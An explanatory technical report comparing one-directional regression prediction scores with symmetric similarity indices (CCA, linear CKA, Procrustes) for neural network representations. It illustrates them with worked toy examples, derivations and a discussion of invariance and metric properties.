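# One-directional prediction scores and symmetric similarity indices for comparing neural representations

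## Representations as matrices and two ways of comparing them

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces one number, its activation, for each input. Machine learning researchers call the pattern of activations across a layer the layer's representation of the input, and neuroscientists use the same word for the responses of a population of recorded neurons. Both groups often need to compare two representations, which may come from two layers of one network, the same layer in two networks, or a network and a region of the brain.

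Researchers have not agreed on how to compare representations, and a 2023 survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, lists more than thirty measures. Some are prediction scores, for which a researcher fits a map from one representation to the other and reports how much of the second it recovers. Others are symmetric indices, which give the same value whichever representation comes first. The neuroscientist Alex Williams argues in *Mind over metrics*, an essay in The Transmitter, that the two kinds of measure answer different questions. A good prediction shows that the first system holds enough information to reconstruct the second, while a high score on a geometric index shows that the two arrange their information in similar ways.

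### The activation matrix

Suppose an experimenter feeds n inputs to a network and records the activation of every unit in one layer. These activations form a matrix A, with one row per input and one column per unit. A second network, given the same inputs in the same order, produces a matrix B with the same number of rows but possibly a different number of columns.

This section uses a toy example with four photographs: a cat indoors, a cat outdoors, a dog indoors and a dog outdoors. Network A has two units. The first has activations 8, 8, 2 and 2, so it separates cats from dogs. The second has activations 3, 1, 3 and 1, so it separates indoor scenes from outdoor ones, but less strongly.

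Researchers first center each column by subtracting its mean, which is the unit's baseline and doesn't show how the inputs differ. The column means of A are 5 and 2, and the centered columns are (3, 3, −3, −3) and (1, −1, 1, −1). When A and B are both centered, AᵀB divided by n − 1 gives the covariance of every unit in A with every unit in B. All the formulas below assume centered columns.

The singular value decomposition, A = UΣVᵀ, then splits the matrix into separate directions. Each column of V is a direction in the space of units, that is, a weighted mix of them. The matching column of U is that mix's pattern of values across the inputs, scaled to length one, and the singular value σ on the diagonal of Σ is the pattern's strength. Different patterns are uncorrelated. The variance along each direction is σ² divided by n − 1, and the list of these variances from largest to smallest is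 the variance spectrum. In the toy case, the directions coincide with the two units and the squared singular values are 36 and 4, so the animal direction accounts for 90% of the total variance and the setting direction for 10%.

The rest of this report uses two measures of the size of a matrix. The Frobenius norm, written with a subscript F, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values. The nuclear norm, written with a subscript asterisk, is the sum of the singular values.

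Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) explain in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* why we can't compare two representations by subtracting one matrix from the other. The order of the units is arbitrary, so shuffling the columns of A leaves the network unchanged but produces a large difference between the shuffled matrix and the original. Every measure has to ignore some differences of this kind, and measures vary in which ones they ignore.

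### Whether two networks learned the same thing

Two image classifiers with the same architecture and training images but different random starting weights usually end up about equally accurate. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether such networks learn largely the same features or quite different ones that perform similarly well.

Networks that differ only in their starting weights may learn different representations. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) trained sets of five networks from different starting weights, using two common architectures and two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each layer, they compared two networks by finding the largest pair of unit groups, one from each network, in which linear combinations of the units in either group could reproduce every unit in the other,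 within a set tolerance. Their score was the share of all units that belonged to these groups. It was very low in most convolutional layers (the layers that scan an image for local patterns) and almost zero in deep networks. Layers nearest the input and output sometimes scored higher, which they attributed to the networks sharing the same images and labels. They left open whether the networks really differed or the measure was poor.

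A year later, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy, using either linear CKA or canonical correlation analysis (both defined below), and checked whether it was at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, but only 10.6% or 1.4% of the time with canonical correlation analysis, depending on how they summarized the correlations. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

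Both findings can be true of the same networks. Kornblith and colleagues observed that the directions of largest variance are similar across copies, and CKA depends mainly on those directions. Wang and colleagues required a close match for each unit's full activity, including any part outside the shared directions. The test by Kornblith and colleagues also assumes that layers at the same depth should correspond, so it favors measures that show this correspondence.

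The same problem affects a larger claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks represent the world more similarly as they grow, even when some process images and others text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrected the similarity scores for the agreement that wide and deep networks show by chance. After the correction, the trend largely disappeared under measures of overall geometry such as CKA, but remained under a measure that checks only whether the same inputs are near neighbors in both networks.

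### Four measures and their formulas

In the toy case, let network B have the columns (1, 1, −1, −1) and (3, −3, 3, −3). B encodes the same two distinctions as A but with their strengths reversed, so setting accounts for 90% of the variance and animal for 10%.

**Linear regression.** The researcher looks for a matrix of weights W that makes AW as close as possible to B. Here A is the source and B the target. The score is the share of the target's total variance that the fit reproduces:

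$$R^2(A\to B)=1-\frac{\min_W \lVert B-AW\rVert_F^2}{\lVert B\rVert_F^2}=\frac{\lVert Q_A^\top B\rVert_F^2}{\lVert B\rVert_F^2}$$

The matrix $Q_A$ is an orthonormal basis for the columns of A, meaning a set of perpendicular patterns of length one that can be combined to build every column of A. The columns of U with nonzero singular values form such a basis. The second form of the equation holds because the best linear prediction of a column of B is its perpendicular projection onto the space spanned by A's columns. R² is the fraction of B that lies inside that space. A's singular values drop out of the formula, so the score ignores how much of A's variance lies along each pattern. In the toy case R² equals 1 because dividing A's animal unit by 3 and multiplying its setting unit by 3 gives B exactly. The reverse score, R²(B→A), is also 1 here, but the two scores usually differ. Notation varies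 between papers, and Kornblith and colleagues predict the first matrix from the second.

**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA).** This method discards the variances on both sides. It finds the mix of A's units and the mix of B's units that correlate most strongly across the inputs. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower representation has no directions left. The correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on are the singular values of the product of the two bases, and a common summary is their mean square:

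$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2=\frac{\lVert Q_A^\top Q_B\rVert_F^2}{p}$$

where p is the number of units in the narrower representation, provided that no unit is a linear mix of the others. Some authors average the correlations without squaring them. Williams and colleagues describe CCA as whitening, which means rescaling every direction to equal variance, followed by the best rotation. It compares the spaces that the units span and ignores both variance spectra. Both toy networks span the same space, so CCA gives 1.

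**Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA).** CKA starts from the inputs instead of the units. The product AAᵀ is an n-by-n table whose entries are dot products between inputs, large and positive where network A responds to two photographs alike. In the toy case A gives the two cat photographs a similarity of 8, while B gives the same pair −8, because for B the difference in setting outweighs the shared animal. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, each read as one long list of numbers. The dot product of the tables equals the squared Frobenius norm of AᵀB, which gives the usual formula:

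$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\lVert A^\top B\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^\top A\rVert_F\,\lVert B^\top B\rVert_F}$$

For the toy networks this is 288/1312, or about 0.22. Kornblith and colleagues used the singular value decomposition to rewrite the numerator as a sum over every pairing of a pattern in A with a pattern in B, with each pair's squared overlap weighted by the product of the two variances. CCA sums the same squared overlaps with equal weights. CKA doesn't depend on the choice of axes or the overall scale, and patterns with little variance barely affect it. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), long established in neuroscience, compares tables of dissimilarities between inputs. In *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, Williams (2025) proved that RSA with squared Euclidean distances and a cosine comparison equals linear CKA once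 the tables are centered.

**Procrustes similarity.** The last measure fits a map, as regression does, but allows only rotations and reflections. If Q ranges over these, the smallest squared distance between A and BQ is

$$\min_Q \lVert A-BQ\rVert_F^2=\lVert A\rVert_F^2+\lVert B\rVert_F^2-2\lVert A^\top B\rVert_*$$

Only the last term depends on how well the representations match. Dividing it by the sizes of the two matrices gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

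$$\mathrm{Procrustes}(A,B)=\frac{\lVert A^\top B\rVert_*}{\lVert A\rVert_F\,\lVert B\rVert_F}$$

For the toy networks this is 24/40, or 0.6. A rotation can align one cloud of points with another but cannot stretch it, so the reversed strengths still make the match worse. When the networks differ in width, one can add columns of zeros to the narrower matrix, as *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) notes in comparing language models' representations of scientific articles. Like CKA, the measure ignores rotation and overall scale.

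*Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains the difference between CKA and Procrustes similarity using the singular values of AᵀB, each of which gives the strength of one shared pattern. CKA sums the squares of these values, while Procrustes sums the values themselves. A shared pattern ten times as strong as another therefore adds a hundred times as much to CKA's numerator, but ten times as much to the Procrustes numerator.

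A measure can fit a map and still be symmetric, as CCA and Procrustes are. Procrustes is symmetric because rotations preserve lengths and can be undone, so rotating A toward B leaves the same gap as rotating B toward A. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) showed in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that Procrustes similarity can also be computed from only the matrices AAᵀ and BBᵀ, without fitting a rotation. In this form it is called normalized Bures similarity.

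### Invariance

The toy networks score 1, 1, 0.22 and 0.6 on the four measures. Whether they "learned the same thing" depends on which differences ought to count, and the usual way to state this is by invariance. A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying it to a representation never changes the score. Three kinds of transformation matter most:

- An invertible linear map replaces the units with new mixes of them, in a way that one can reverse. It can stretch some directions and shrink others.
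- A rotation, a term that here includes reflections and reorderings of the units, keeps all distances and angles between inputs.
- Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number.

| Measure | Invertible linear map | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Same value if A and B swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R²(A→B) | Source only | Yes | Yes | No |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear CKA | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
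| Procrustes similarity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some published tables differ from this one. Klabunde and colleagues list regression as not invariant to invertible linear maps, because their definition requires the score to stay the same when either representation is transformed. They also list the Procrustes measure as sensitive to uniform scaling, because they use the raw distance without dividing by the sizes of the matrices.

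Researchers disagree about whether invariance to every invertible linear map is desirable. The argument for it is that a network's next layer begins by multiplying the activations by a weight matrix, so transforming the activations and applying the inverse transformation to those weights leaves the output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training is sensitive to scale. In linear models, gradient descent (the standard training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps) learns first along the input directions with the most variance. They add that the high-variance directions recur across networks, and that distances between inputs, which depend mostly on those directions, have proved useful in practice. The toy networks are equivalent on the first view, because a later layer could extract animal or setting from either, but they differ on the second, because a dog and a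 cat are far apart in one and close together in the other.

### Fitting a regression on limited data

The R² formula above measures the best fit to the inputs used to fit the weights. With many units and few inputs, a regression can overfit, meaning that its weights capture chance patterns in the sample and predict poorly on new inputs. Researchers guard against this with cross-validation. They divide the inputs into several parts, fit the weights on all but one, score the predictions on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once.

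Most also add a ridge penalty. Instead of minimizing the squared error alone, they minimize

$$\lVert B-AW\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2$$

so that large weights carry a cost, of a strength set by λ. The choice of λ can change the score considerably, because reading a strong target pattern from a weak source pattern takes a large weight. In the toy case, predicting B's setting unit takes a weight of 3 on A's, while the animal unit needs only 1/3. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, used a default λ of 100 with five-part cross-validation to compare networks with recordings from monkeys. Others let the data decide. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026), the procedure tries several penalties on subdivisions of the training inputs and keeps the best one, so that the test inputs have no influence on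 the choice.

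## What a linear regression score measures and why it has a direction

A regression score is simplest when the researcher fits the weights without a ridge penalty and scores them on the same inputs rather than held-out ones. This case has an exact solution, in which the score depends on the variance spectrum of the target B but not on that of the source A. This is one reason the score usually changes when the researcher swaps source and target.

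### The score as a projection

The weights that minimize the squared error are W = (AᵀA)⁻¹AᵀB, provided that no unit of A is a linear mix of the others. Replacing A by its singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ gives the predictions:

$$AW = U\Sigma V^\top\,(V\Sigma^{-2}V^\top)\,V\Sigma U^\top B = UU^\top B$$

Each VᵀV equals the identity matrix, and so does ΣΣ⁻²Σ, which leaves only UUᵀ. This matrix projects each column of B orthogonally onto A's span. The span contains every pattern across the inputs that a linear combination of A's units can produce. Any other orthonormal basis Q_A of the span gives the same projection.

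Σ has dropped out, because regression can make up for a weak pattern with a large weight.

The errors, E = B − Q_AQ_AᵀB, are perpendicular to the predictions, so Pythagoras's theorem applies. Multiplying by Q_A doesn't change lengths, so the predictions have the same size as Q_AᵀB:

$$\lVert B\rVert_F^2=\lVert Q_A^\top B\rVert_F^2+\lVert E\rVert_F^2$$

Dividing by ‖B‖_F² shows that the two forms of R²(A→B) given earlier, 1 − ‖E‖_F² / ‖B‖_F² and ‖Q_AᵀB‖_F² / ‖B‖_F², are equal.

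We can get the same overall score by fitting a separate regression for each unit of B and averaging the R² values, weighted by each unit's variance. For example, if B has two units with variances of 9 and 1 and R² values of 1 and 0, the overall score is 0.9.

Kornblith and colleagues, who give this derivation, knew of no earlier study that had used linear regression to measure the similarity of neural networks. But psychologists had known the same score since the 1960s as the index of redundancy, which measures how well one set of variables predicts another. *On the Optimality of the Simultaneous Redundancy Transformations* (Tyler, 1982) gives a reason to want the score's one-sided invariance. An investigator may care more about predicting a combination of variables that accounts for much of the total variance than one that accounts for little. A measure built only from canonical correlations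 does not distinguish between the two.

### Regression, CCA and CKA as sums over the same overlaps

Like CCA and CKA, regression can be written as a weighted sum of the squared overlaps between A's principal patterns and B's. Let $u_i^A$ be the i-th column of U for A, and let $a_i$ be the square of its singular value. Let $u_j^B$ and $b_j$ be the same quantities for B. Strictly, $a_i$ and $b_j$ are variances multiplied by n − 1, but that factor cancels from every formula below. The squared overlap of two patterns is

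$$m_{ij}=(u_i^A\cdot u_j^B)^2$$

It equals 1 if the patterns are the same up to sign and 0 if they are uncorrelated. To bring the overlaps into the regression formula, substitute B = U_BΣ_BV_Bᵀ. The rotation V_B doesn't affect the Frobenius norm, so the numerator ‖Q_AᵀB‖_F² becomes ‖U_AᵀU_BΣ_B‖_F², which is the sum of all the $m_{ij}$ multiplied by $b_j$. The same substitution in the other two formulas gives:

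$$R^2(A\to B)=\frac{\sum_{i,j} b_j\,m_{ij}}{\sum_j b_j}$$

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}}{p}$$

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\,m_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j b_j^2}}$$

Linear regression weights each overlap by the target's variance alone, whereas CCA uses neither representation's variance and CKA uses both. Kornblith and colleagues derived all three sums. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) writes CCA and CKA in terms of a single matrix of squared overlaps.

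That matrix also shows why regression has a direction, since the scores in both directions use the same overlaps but sum and weight them differently. The matrix has a row for each of A's patterns and a column for each of B's. The total of column j is the share of B's j-th pattern that lies in A's span, a number between 0 and 1. R²(A→B) is the average of the column totals, weighted by B's variances. R²(B→A) is the average of the row totals, weighted by A's variances.

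When each representation's variance is spread evenly across its patterns, the measures divide the same sum by different numbers. Suppose that A has r_A patterns of equal variance, B has r_B, and the squared overlaps between them sum to S. Then R²(A→B) is S/r_B, R²(B→A) is S/r_A, and CKA is their geometric mean, S/√(r_A r_B). CCA divides S by the smaller of r_A and r_B, so it equals the R² for predicting the representation with fewer patterns. If r_A and r_B are equal, all four values are the same. Any disagreement between them must therefore come from a difference in rank (the number of patterns with nonzero variance) or from variance that is spread unevenly across patterns.

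Regression lies partway between CCA and CKA. The numerator of CKA is the dot product of the tables AAᵀ and BBᵀ, and the numerator of CCA is the dot product of Q_AQ_Aᵀ and Q_BQ_Bᵀ. Regression takes Q_AQ_Aᵀ from CCA for the source and BBᵀ from CKA for the target. It follows that R²(A→B) is the CKA between a whitened source and an unmodified target, multiplied by a correction:

$$R^2(A\to B)=\mathrm{CKA}(Q_A,B)\,\sqrt{\frac{r_A}{D_B}},\qquad D_B=\frac{\left(\sum_j b_j\right)^2}{\sum_j b_j^2}$$

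D_B is the participation ratio, the usual measure of effective dimensionality. It equals 1 when all of B's variance lies along one direction and rises to B's rank when every direction has the same variance. The correction is therefore large when a high-rank source predicts a target that varies mostly along a few directions. Kornblith and colleagues give an equivalent identity with the target's width under the square root. The algebra requires the source's width, but the two are the same for layers of equal width.

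Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, give these tables a practical meaning by considering a downstream neuron that approximates a signal z with a weighted sum of a representation's units, subject to a penalty. If the penalty is on the size of the weights, the neuron's best output is proportional to AAᵀz, so signals that A carries strongly are reproduced strongly. If the penalty is on the neuron's own activity, the best output is proportional to Q_AQ_Aᵀz, which does not depend on A's variances. CKA is the normalized average agreement between two such neurons, one reading A and one reading B, when weights are penalized, and CCA is the same quantity when activity is penalized. A regression score corresponds to penalizing activity for the neuron that reads the source and weights for the neuron that reads the target.

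The source's variances drop out only in the exact fit. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, studied regressions from 32 vision networks to recordings from visual cortex, with 60% of the images for fitting and the rest for testing. They computed the share of the neural variance that lies along each of the network's patterns:

$$W_i=\frac{\sum_j b_j\,m_{ij}}{\sum_j b_j}$$

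These shares don't depend on the network's variances, and their sum over every pattern with nonzero variance is R²(A→B). But with a limited number of training images, a regression learns the high-variance source patterns first, so the variances affect the score on new images.

To separate the two influences, Canatar and colleagues paired the variances from the first or last stage of a network with the shares W_i from either stage, and calculated the error each pairing would produce. For V1, an early visual area, variances from the first stage lowered the error, while the choice of W_i made little difference. For inferior temporal cortex, a later area, W_i from the last stage lowered the error. So a published regression score can depend on the source's spectrum even though the formula for R²(A→B) doesn't contain it.

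### Three worked examples

Three small cases separate the effect of direction from the effect of scaling. They use the four photographs from the toy example, in the order cat indoors, cat outdoors, dog indoors, dog outdoors. The pattern u₁ = (½, ½, −½, −½) distinguishes cats from dogs, and u₂ = (½, −½, ½, −½) distinguishes indoor from outdoor scenes. Both patterns have length one and mean zero, and they are uncorrelated.

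| Case | A | B | R²(A→B) | R²(B→A) | CCA | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | [3u₁, u₂] | [u₁] | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.949 |
| (b) | [u₁, 3u₂] | [u₁] | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.110 | 0.316 |
| (c) | [u₁, 10u₂] | [10u₁, u₂] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.198 |

In case (a), A carries the animal strongly and the setting weakly, while B carries only the animal. B's single pattern lies in A's span, so R²(A→B) is 1. B can reproduce A's animal unit, which has variance 9, but none of its setting unit, which has variance 1, so R²(B→A) is 9/10. CKA is 9/√82, or 0.994, and Procrustes similarity is 3/√10, or 0.949. The missing setting lowers CKA by less than 0.01 because CKA's denominator combines the squares of the variances, 81 and 1.

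In **case (b)**, A carries the setting more strongly than the animal. The overlaps are the same as in (a), and R²(A→B) is still 1. R²(B→A) falls to 1/10, because the animal now accounts for only a tenth of A's variance. CKA falls to 1/√82 and Procrustes similarity to 1/√10.

Dividing A's first unit by 3 and multiplying its second by 3, which is an invertible linear map, turns A in case (a) into A in case (b). This leaves R²(A→B) unchanged but lowers R²(B→A) from 0.9 to 0.1. A researcher who reports only R²(A→B) gets a perfect score in both cases. Fitting the reverse regression as well shows that A contains something B lacks, and how much of A's variance it accounts for.

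In **case (c)**, both networks carry both distinctions, but each distinction is strong in one network and weak in the other. The two networks span the same space, so each predicts the other perfectly. The only nonzero overlaps are u₁ with u₁ and u₂ with u₂. CKA gives each overlap a weight of 1 × 100, so the CKA score is 200/10,001, or 0.020. Procrustes similarity is 20/101, or 0.198.

If the strengths differ by a factor of k instead of 10, CKA is 2k²/(1 + k⁴) and Procrustes similarity is 2k/(1 + k²). For the toy networks A and B, k = 3, so CKA is 0.22 and Procrustes similarity is 0.6. As k grows, both indices approach zero while R² stays at 1 in each direction.

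Regression and CKA disagree for two reasons. In (a) and (b), they disagree because the regression score has a direction, and R²(A→B) does not measure what A has and B lacks. In (c), the two regression scores are equal, so direction does not explain the disagreement. CKA is low there because it depends on how strongly both networks carry each pattern, while the regression score does not depend on the source's scaling.

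Making regression symmetric addresses only one of these reasons. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) takes the lower of R²(A→B) and R²(B→A), so a pair scores well only if each representation can reconstruct the other. The three cases then score 0.9, 0.1 and 1. Kornblith and colleagues added the scores for the two directions in their layer-matching test. Neither rule can lower the score in (c), because both directions already have the maximum score.

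What does lower it is a restriction on the maps. If the regression may only rotate the source and scale all of it by one number, the share of variance that it explains is

$$1-\frac{\min_{c,Q}\lVert B-cAQ\rVert_F^2}{\lVert B\rVert_F^2}=\left(\frac{\lVert A^\top B\rVert_*}{\lVert A\rVert_F\,\lVert B\rVert_F}\right)^2$$

This is the square of Procrustes similarity, and it is the same in both directions. It equals 0.9 for (a), 0.1 for (b) and 0.039 for (c). The values for (a) and (b) equal R²(B→A) because B has a single unit in those cases. A linear map can only choose a direction for that unit and change its length, and a rotation with scaling can do the same.

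Almudévar and Ortega compared these classes of maps on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image classifiers. Unrestricted linear maps scored highest in every pair, followed by rotations with scaling and then by rotations alone, as they must because each class contains the next. The experiment also showed that CKA resembles the score for rotations with scaling, which accounted for 94% of the variation in CKA among fully connected networks. Case (c) suggests that unrestricted regression would be a poorer guide to CKA because it can stretch weak patterns until they match strong ones.

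Matching the networks unit by unit wouldn't settle (c) either. *Contravariance Theory* argues that the choice of measure matters little for networks that solve hard tasks, because if two such networks match linearly in adjacent layers, their individual units must match too. For rectified linear units, which output zero when their input is negative, its definition of a match lets each unit have its own scaling factor. The units in (c) correspond one to one, with factors of 10 and 1/10, so they fully satisfy this definition even though CKA is 0.020.

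Like CKA, regression gives little weight to target patterns with little variance. Cloos and colleagues showed this by starting from random noise and adjusting it step by step to raise its score against a reference dataset with two principal components. Under regression and CKA, the adjusted data captured the weaker component only after the score was already high, whereas under a Procrustes measure it did so much earlier. When the two components had about the same variance, the data captured both under all the measures. A representation can therefore have a high R² and still miss a distinction that accounts for little of the target's variance, as B does in case (a), where it misses the setting and still scores 0.9.

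### The advantage of a source with many directions

The overlap matrix also sets an upper limit on R²(A→B). Every column total is at most 1, because a pattern can't lie more than completely inside A's span. Every row total is at most 1 for the corresponding reason, and there are r_A rows, so the whole matrix sums to at most r_A. The highest possible score comes from covering B's strongest patterns completely and the others not at all. With B's variances in descending order,

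$$R^2(A\to B)\le\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{r_A} b_j}{\sum_j b_j}$$

A source of rank r can explain at most as much of the target's variance as the target's first r principal patterns do. It reaches this limit when its span contains those patterns. In case (a), B has rank 1 and its one pattern is A's strongest, so R²(B→A) reaches the limit of 0.9. In case (b), the limit is also 0.9, but B's one pattern is A's weaker one, so R²(B→A) is 0.1.

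The limit favors wide sources. Suppose that one representation has 10 independent directions and another has 100. The wide one may explain all of the narrow one. What the narrow one can explain depends on the spectrum of the wide one:

- If all 100 variances are equal, the limit is 0.10.
- If the j-th variance is proportional to 1/j, the limit is 0.56.
- If it is proportional to 1/j², the limit is 0.95.

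Declining spectra like this are common in neural recordings, according to Kang and colleagues, who model the variances as a power of the rank. With the 1/j spectrum, scores of 1 one way and 0.56 the other would mean that the narrow representation had perfectly captured the ten strongest directions of the wide one. Someone who looked only at the gap between the scores might conclude that the narrow representation encoded the wrong things.

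Every direction of the source counts equally toward the limit, even one with almost no variance. Once the source has as many independent directions as the centered inputs allow, the source scores 1 against any target. A higher limit doesn't guarantee a higher score, since a representation with many directions can still lack the patterns that make up a representation with few. But when researchers rank models by how well they predict the same target, the models with more directions have a higher limit.

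### Projection-weighted CCA as a form of regression

Some refinements of CCA also have a direction. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, objected that the average canonical correlation treats every pair of patterns as equally important. They compared each layer of a network during training with its own final state. Many of the canonical correlations were still changing after the network's performance had leveled off, which suggested that those patterns were noise that the task didn't need.

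Their remedy, projection-weighted CCA, gives more weight to the patterns that account for more of a layer's activity. Let B be the layer that supplies the weights, let $h_i$ be B's pattern in the i-th canonical pair, scaled to length one, and let $B_k$ be the k-th unit of B:

$$\mathrm{PWCCA}=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_k \lvert h_i\cdot B_k\rvert$$

In a constructed test, Morcos and colleagues mixed a signal that two networks shared with noise that they didn't. As the share of noise grew, the plain CCA average fell sharply, while the weighted average changed little. In trained networks, those that had learned the true labels of CIFAR-10 images resembled one another more in their later layers than those that had memorized shuffled labels. Both averages showed this broad pattern, but only the weighted average showed a further rise in similarity over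 the last two layers of the networks with true labels.

Kornblith and colleagues showed that this measure becomes the linear regression score if $\rho_i$ is replaced by its square and $\alpha_i$ by the sum of the squared dot products, which is B's variance along $h_i$. If B has no more units than A, the patterns $h_i$ form an orthonormal basis of B's span, so these variances add up to ‖B‖_F². The part of $h_i$ that lies in A's span has squared length $\rho_i^2$, and these parts are perpendicular for different i. The numerator is therefore ‖Q_AᵀB‖_F², and the ratio is R²(A→B).

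The condition on width is needed because CCA finds only as many pairs as the narrower representation has directions. If the target is wider, some of its variance belongs to no pair and is left out of the denominator. In case (a), with B as the source and A as the target, there is one pair, with a correlation of 1. The squared version of the weighted average is therefore 1, although R²(B→A) is 0.9. Dividing by the target's total variance of 10, instead of the 9 that the pair covers, gives the correct value.

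The index of redundancy already had this denominator when Stewart and Love introduced it in 1968. They multiplied each canonical pair's squared correlation by the share of one side's variance that the pair's pattern on that side extracts, then added the products, as Brainder's *Redundancy in canonical correlation analysis* (2019) explains. Tyler credits Gleason with formally proving in 1976 that this sum equals the variance explained by linear prediction. Another proof showed that the index equals the average R² from regressing each target variable separately on the source. Dawson-Saunders and Tatsuoka's *The Effect of Affine Transformation on Redundancy Analysis* (1983) extended that proof to targets with more variables than the source.

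The original form of projection-weighted CCA doesn't square the contributions to each weight, so it isn't quite regression and it depends on the choice of axes. If a single unit carries a pattern with strength 1, it adds 1 to the pattern's weight. If a rotation spreads the same pattern evenly over two units, each adds 0.71 and the weight rises to 1.41, but the squared contributions still sum to 1. Like regression, projection-weighted CCA takes its weights from only one of the two layers. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the distance they compute from it isn't symmetric, and so isn't strictly a distance.

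## Containment, distance and whether similarity must be symmetric

A researcher comparing representations A and B may want to know whether A contains B, meaning that some allowed map computes all of B from A. Containment can hold in only one direction. For example, a list of full addresses contains the postcodes, but the addresses can't be worked out from the postcodes alone. A researcher may instead want to know how far apart A and B are, and a distance is normally the same in both directions. Whether a similarity measure must be symmetric depends largely on which of these the researcher wants to know.

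### Exact and partial containment

When the allowed maps are linear, A contains B if B = AW for some matrix of weights W, which is the same as R²(A→B) = 1. This relation is:

- **reflexive**, because A = AI, where I is the identity matrix;
- **transitive**, because if B = AW and C = BV, then C = A(WV);
- **not symmetric**, because [3u₁, u₂] contains [u₁] but [u₁] doesn't contain [3u₁, u₂].

Mathematicians call a reflexive and transitive relation a preorder. *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* (2024) proves that affine maps, which are linear maps plus a constant shift, give a preorder on language encoders, the networks that turn text into vectors. In practice, if A contains B, any linear classifier that works on B has an equivalent on A, which applies the map W from A to B and then the original classifier.

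Prediction scores below 1 are not transitive. Let A = [u₁], B = [3u₁, u₂] and C = [u₂], where u₁ and u₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A perfectly predicts B's first unit, which has nine tenths of B's variance, so R²(A→B) = 0.9. B contains C, so R²(B→C) = 1. But R²(A→C) = 0, because C contains only the part of B that A cannot predict.

When B predicts C, a high R²(A→B) doesn't guarantee that A also predicts C, unless R²(A→B) is exactly 1. If B = [ku₁, u₂], then R²(A→B) is k²/(1 + k²), which approaches 1 as k grows, while R²(A→C) stays at 0. So if a network predicts a brain area with a score of 0.9, and the brain area perfectly predicts an animal's choices, the network may still not predict those choices at all. If R²(A→B) = 1, then A's span includes B's, so A predicts C at least as well as B does.

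### The argument for a symmetric distance

Williams and colleagues set out to analyze many networks together. They used a database of 432,000 artificial networks, and they also used recorded responses from mouse visual cortex to predict each region's place in the anatomical hierarchy. Work on this scale relies on standard tools that group networks into clusters, find a network's nearest neighbors, or represent every network as a point in a common space.

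Those tools work reliably when given a metric, which is a distance d that is zero only between equivalent representations, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, d(A,C) ≤ d(A,B) + d(B,C). The inequality matters in clustering, for example, because an algorithm that groups A and C because both are close to B relies on A and C not being far from each other.

Regression doesn't supply such a distance, because its score has a direction and also fails the triangle inequality. If we take 1 − R² as the distance, the example above has steps of 0.1 and 0 but a direct distance of 1. No other conversion works either. Suppose a function f turns scores into distances, with f(1) = 0 and lower scores never giving shorter distances. The example with k requires f(0) ≤ f(x) for every score x between 0 and 1, so f must give every score below 1 the same distance, which shows only whether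 A contains B.

Williams concludes in The Transmitter that neuroscientists should not confuse how accurately a model predicts the brain with how similar the two are. He also writes that a true metric provides a map rather than just a number.

The usual scores based on CCA, CKA and RSA also fail the triangle inequality, as Williams and colleagues point out, so it doesn't separate regression from the symmetric indices. Suppose A = [u₁], C = [u₂] and D = [u₁, u₂]. The CKA between D and either of the others is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Measured by 1 − CKA, D is therefore 0.29 from both A and C, but A and C are 1 apart, which is more than the two smaller distances combined. Taking the arccosine of CKA fixes this. CKA is the cosine of an angle between two tables, and the angles here are 45, 45 and 90 degrees, which satisfy the inequality. The same conversion makes Procrustes similarity a metric. The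 requirement therefore rules out some uses of these indices as published, but they can be fixed with a simple formula, which isn't possible for R².

The triangle inequality doesn't require symmetry either. *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* uses hemi-metrics, which satisfy the inequality but need not be symmetric, and cites Lawvere's remark that many of the main theorems about metric spaces don't need symmetry. A hemi-metric can be read as the effort of getting from one place to another, which may be greater uphill than downhill.

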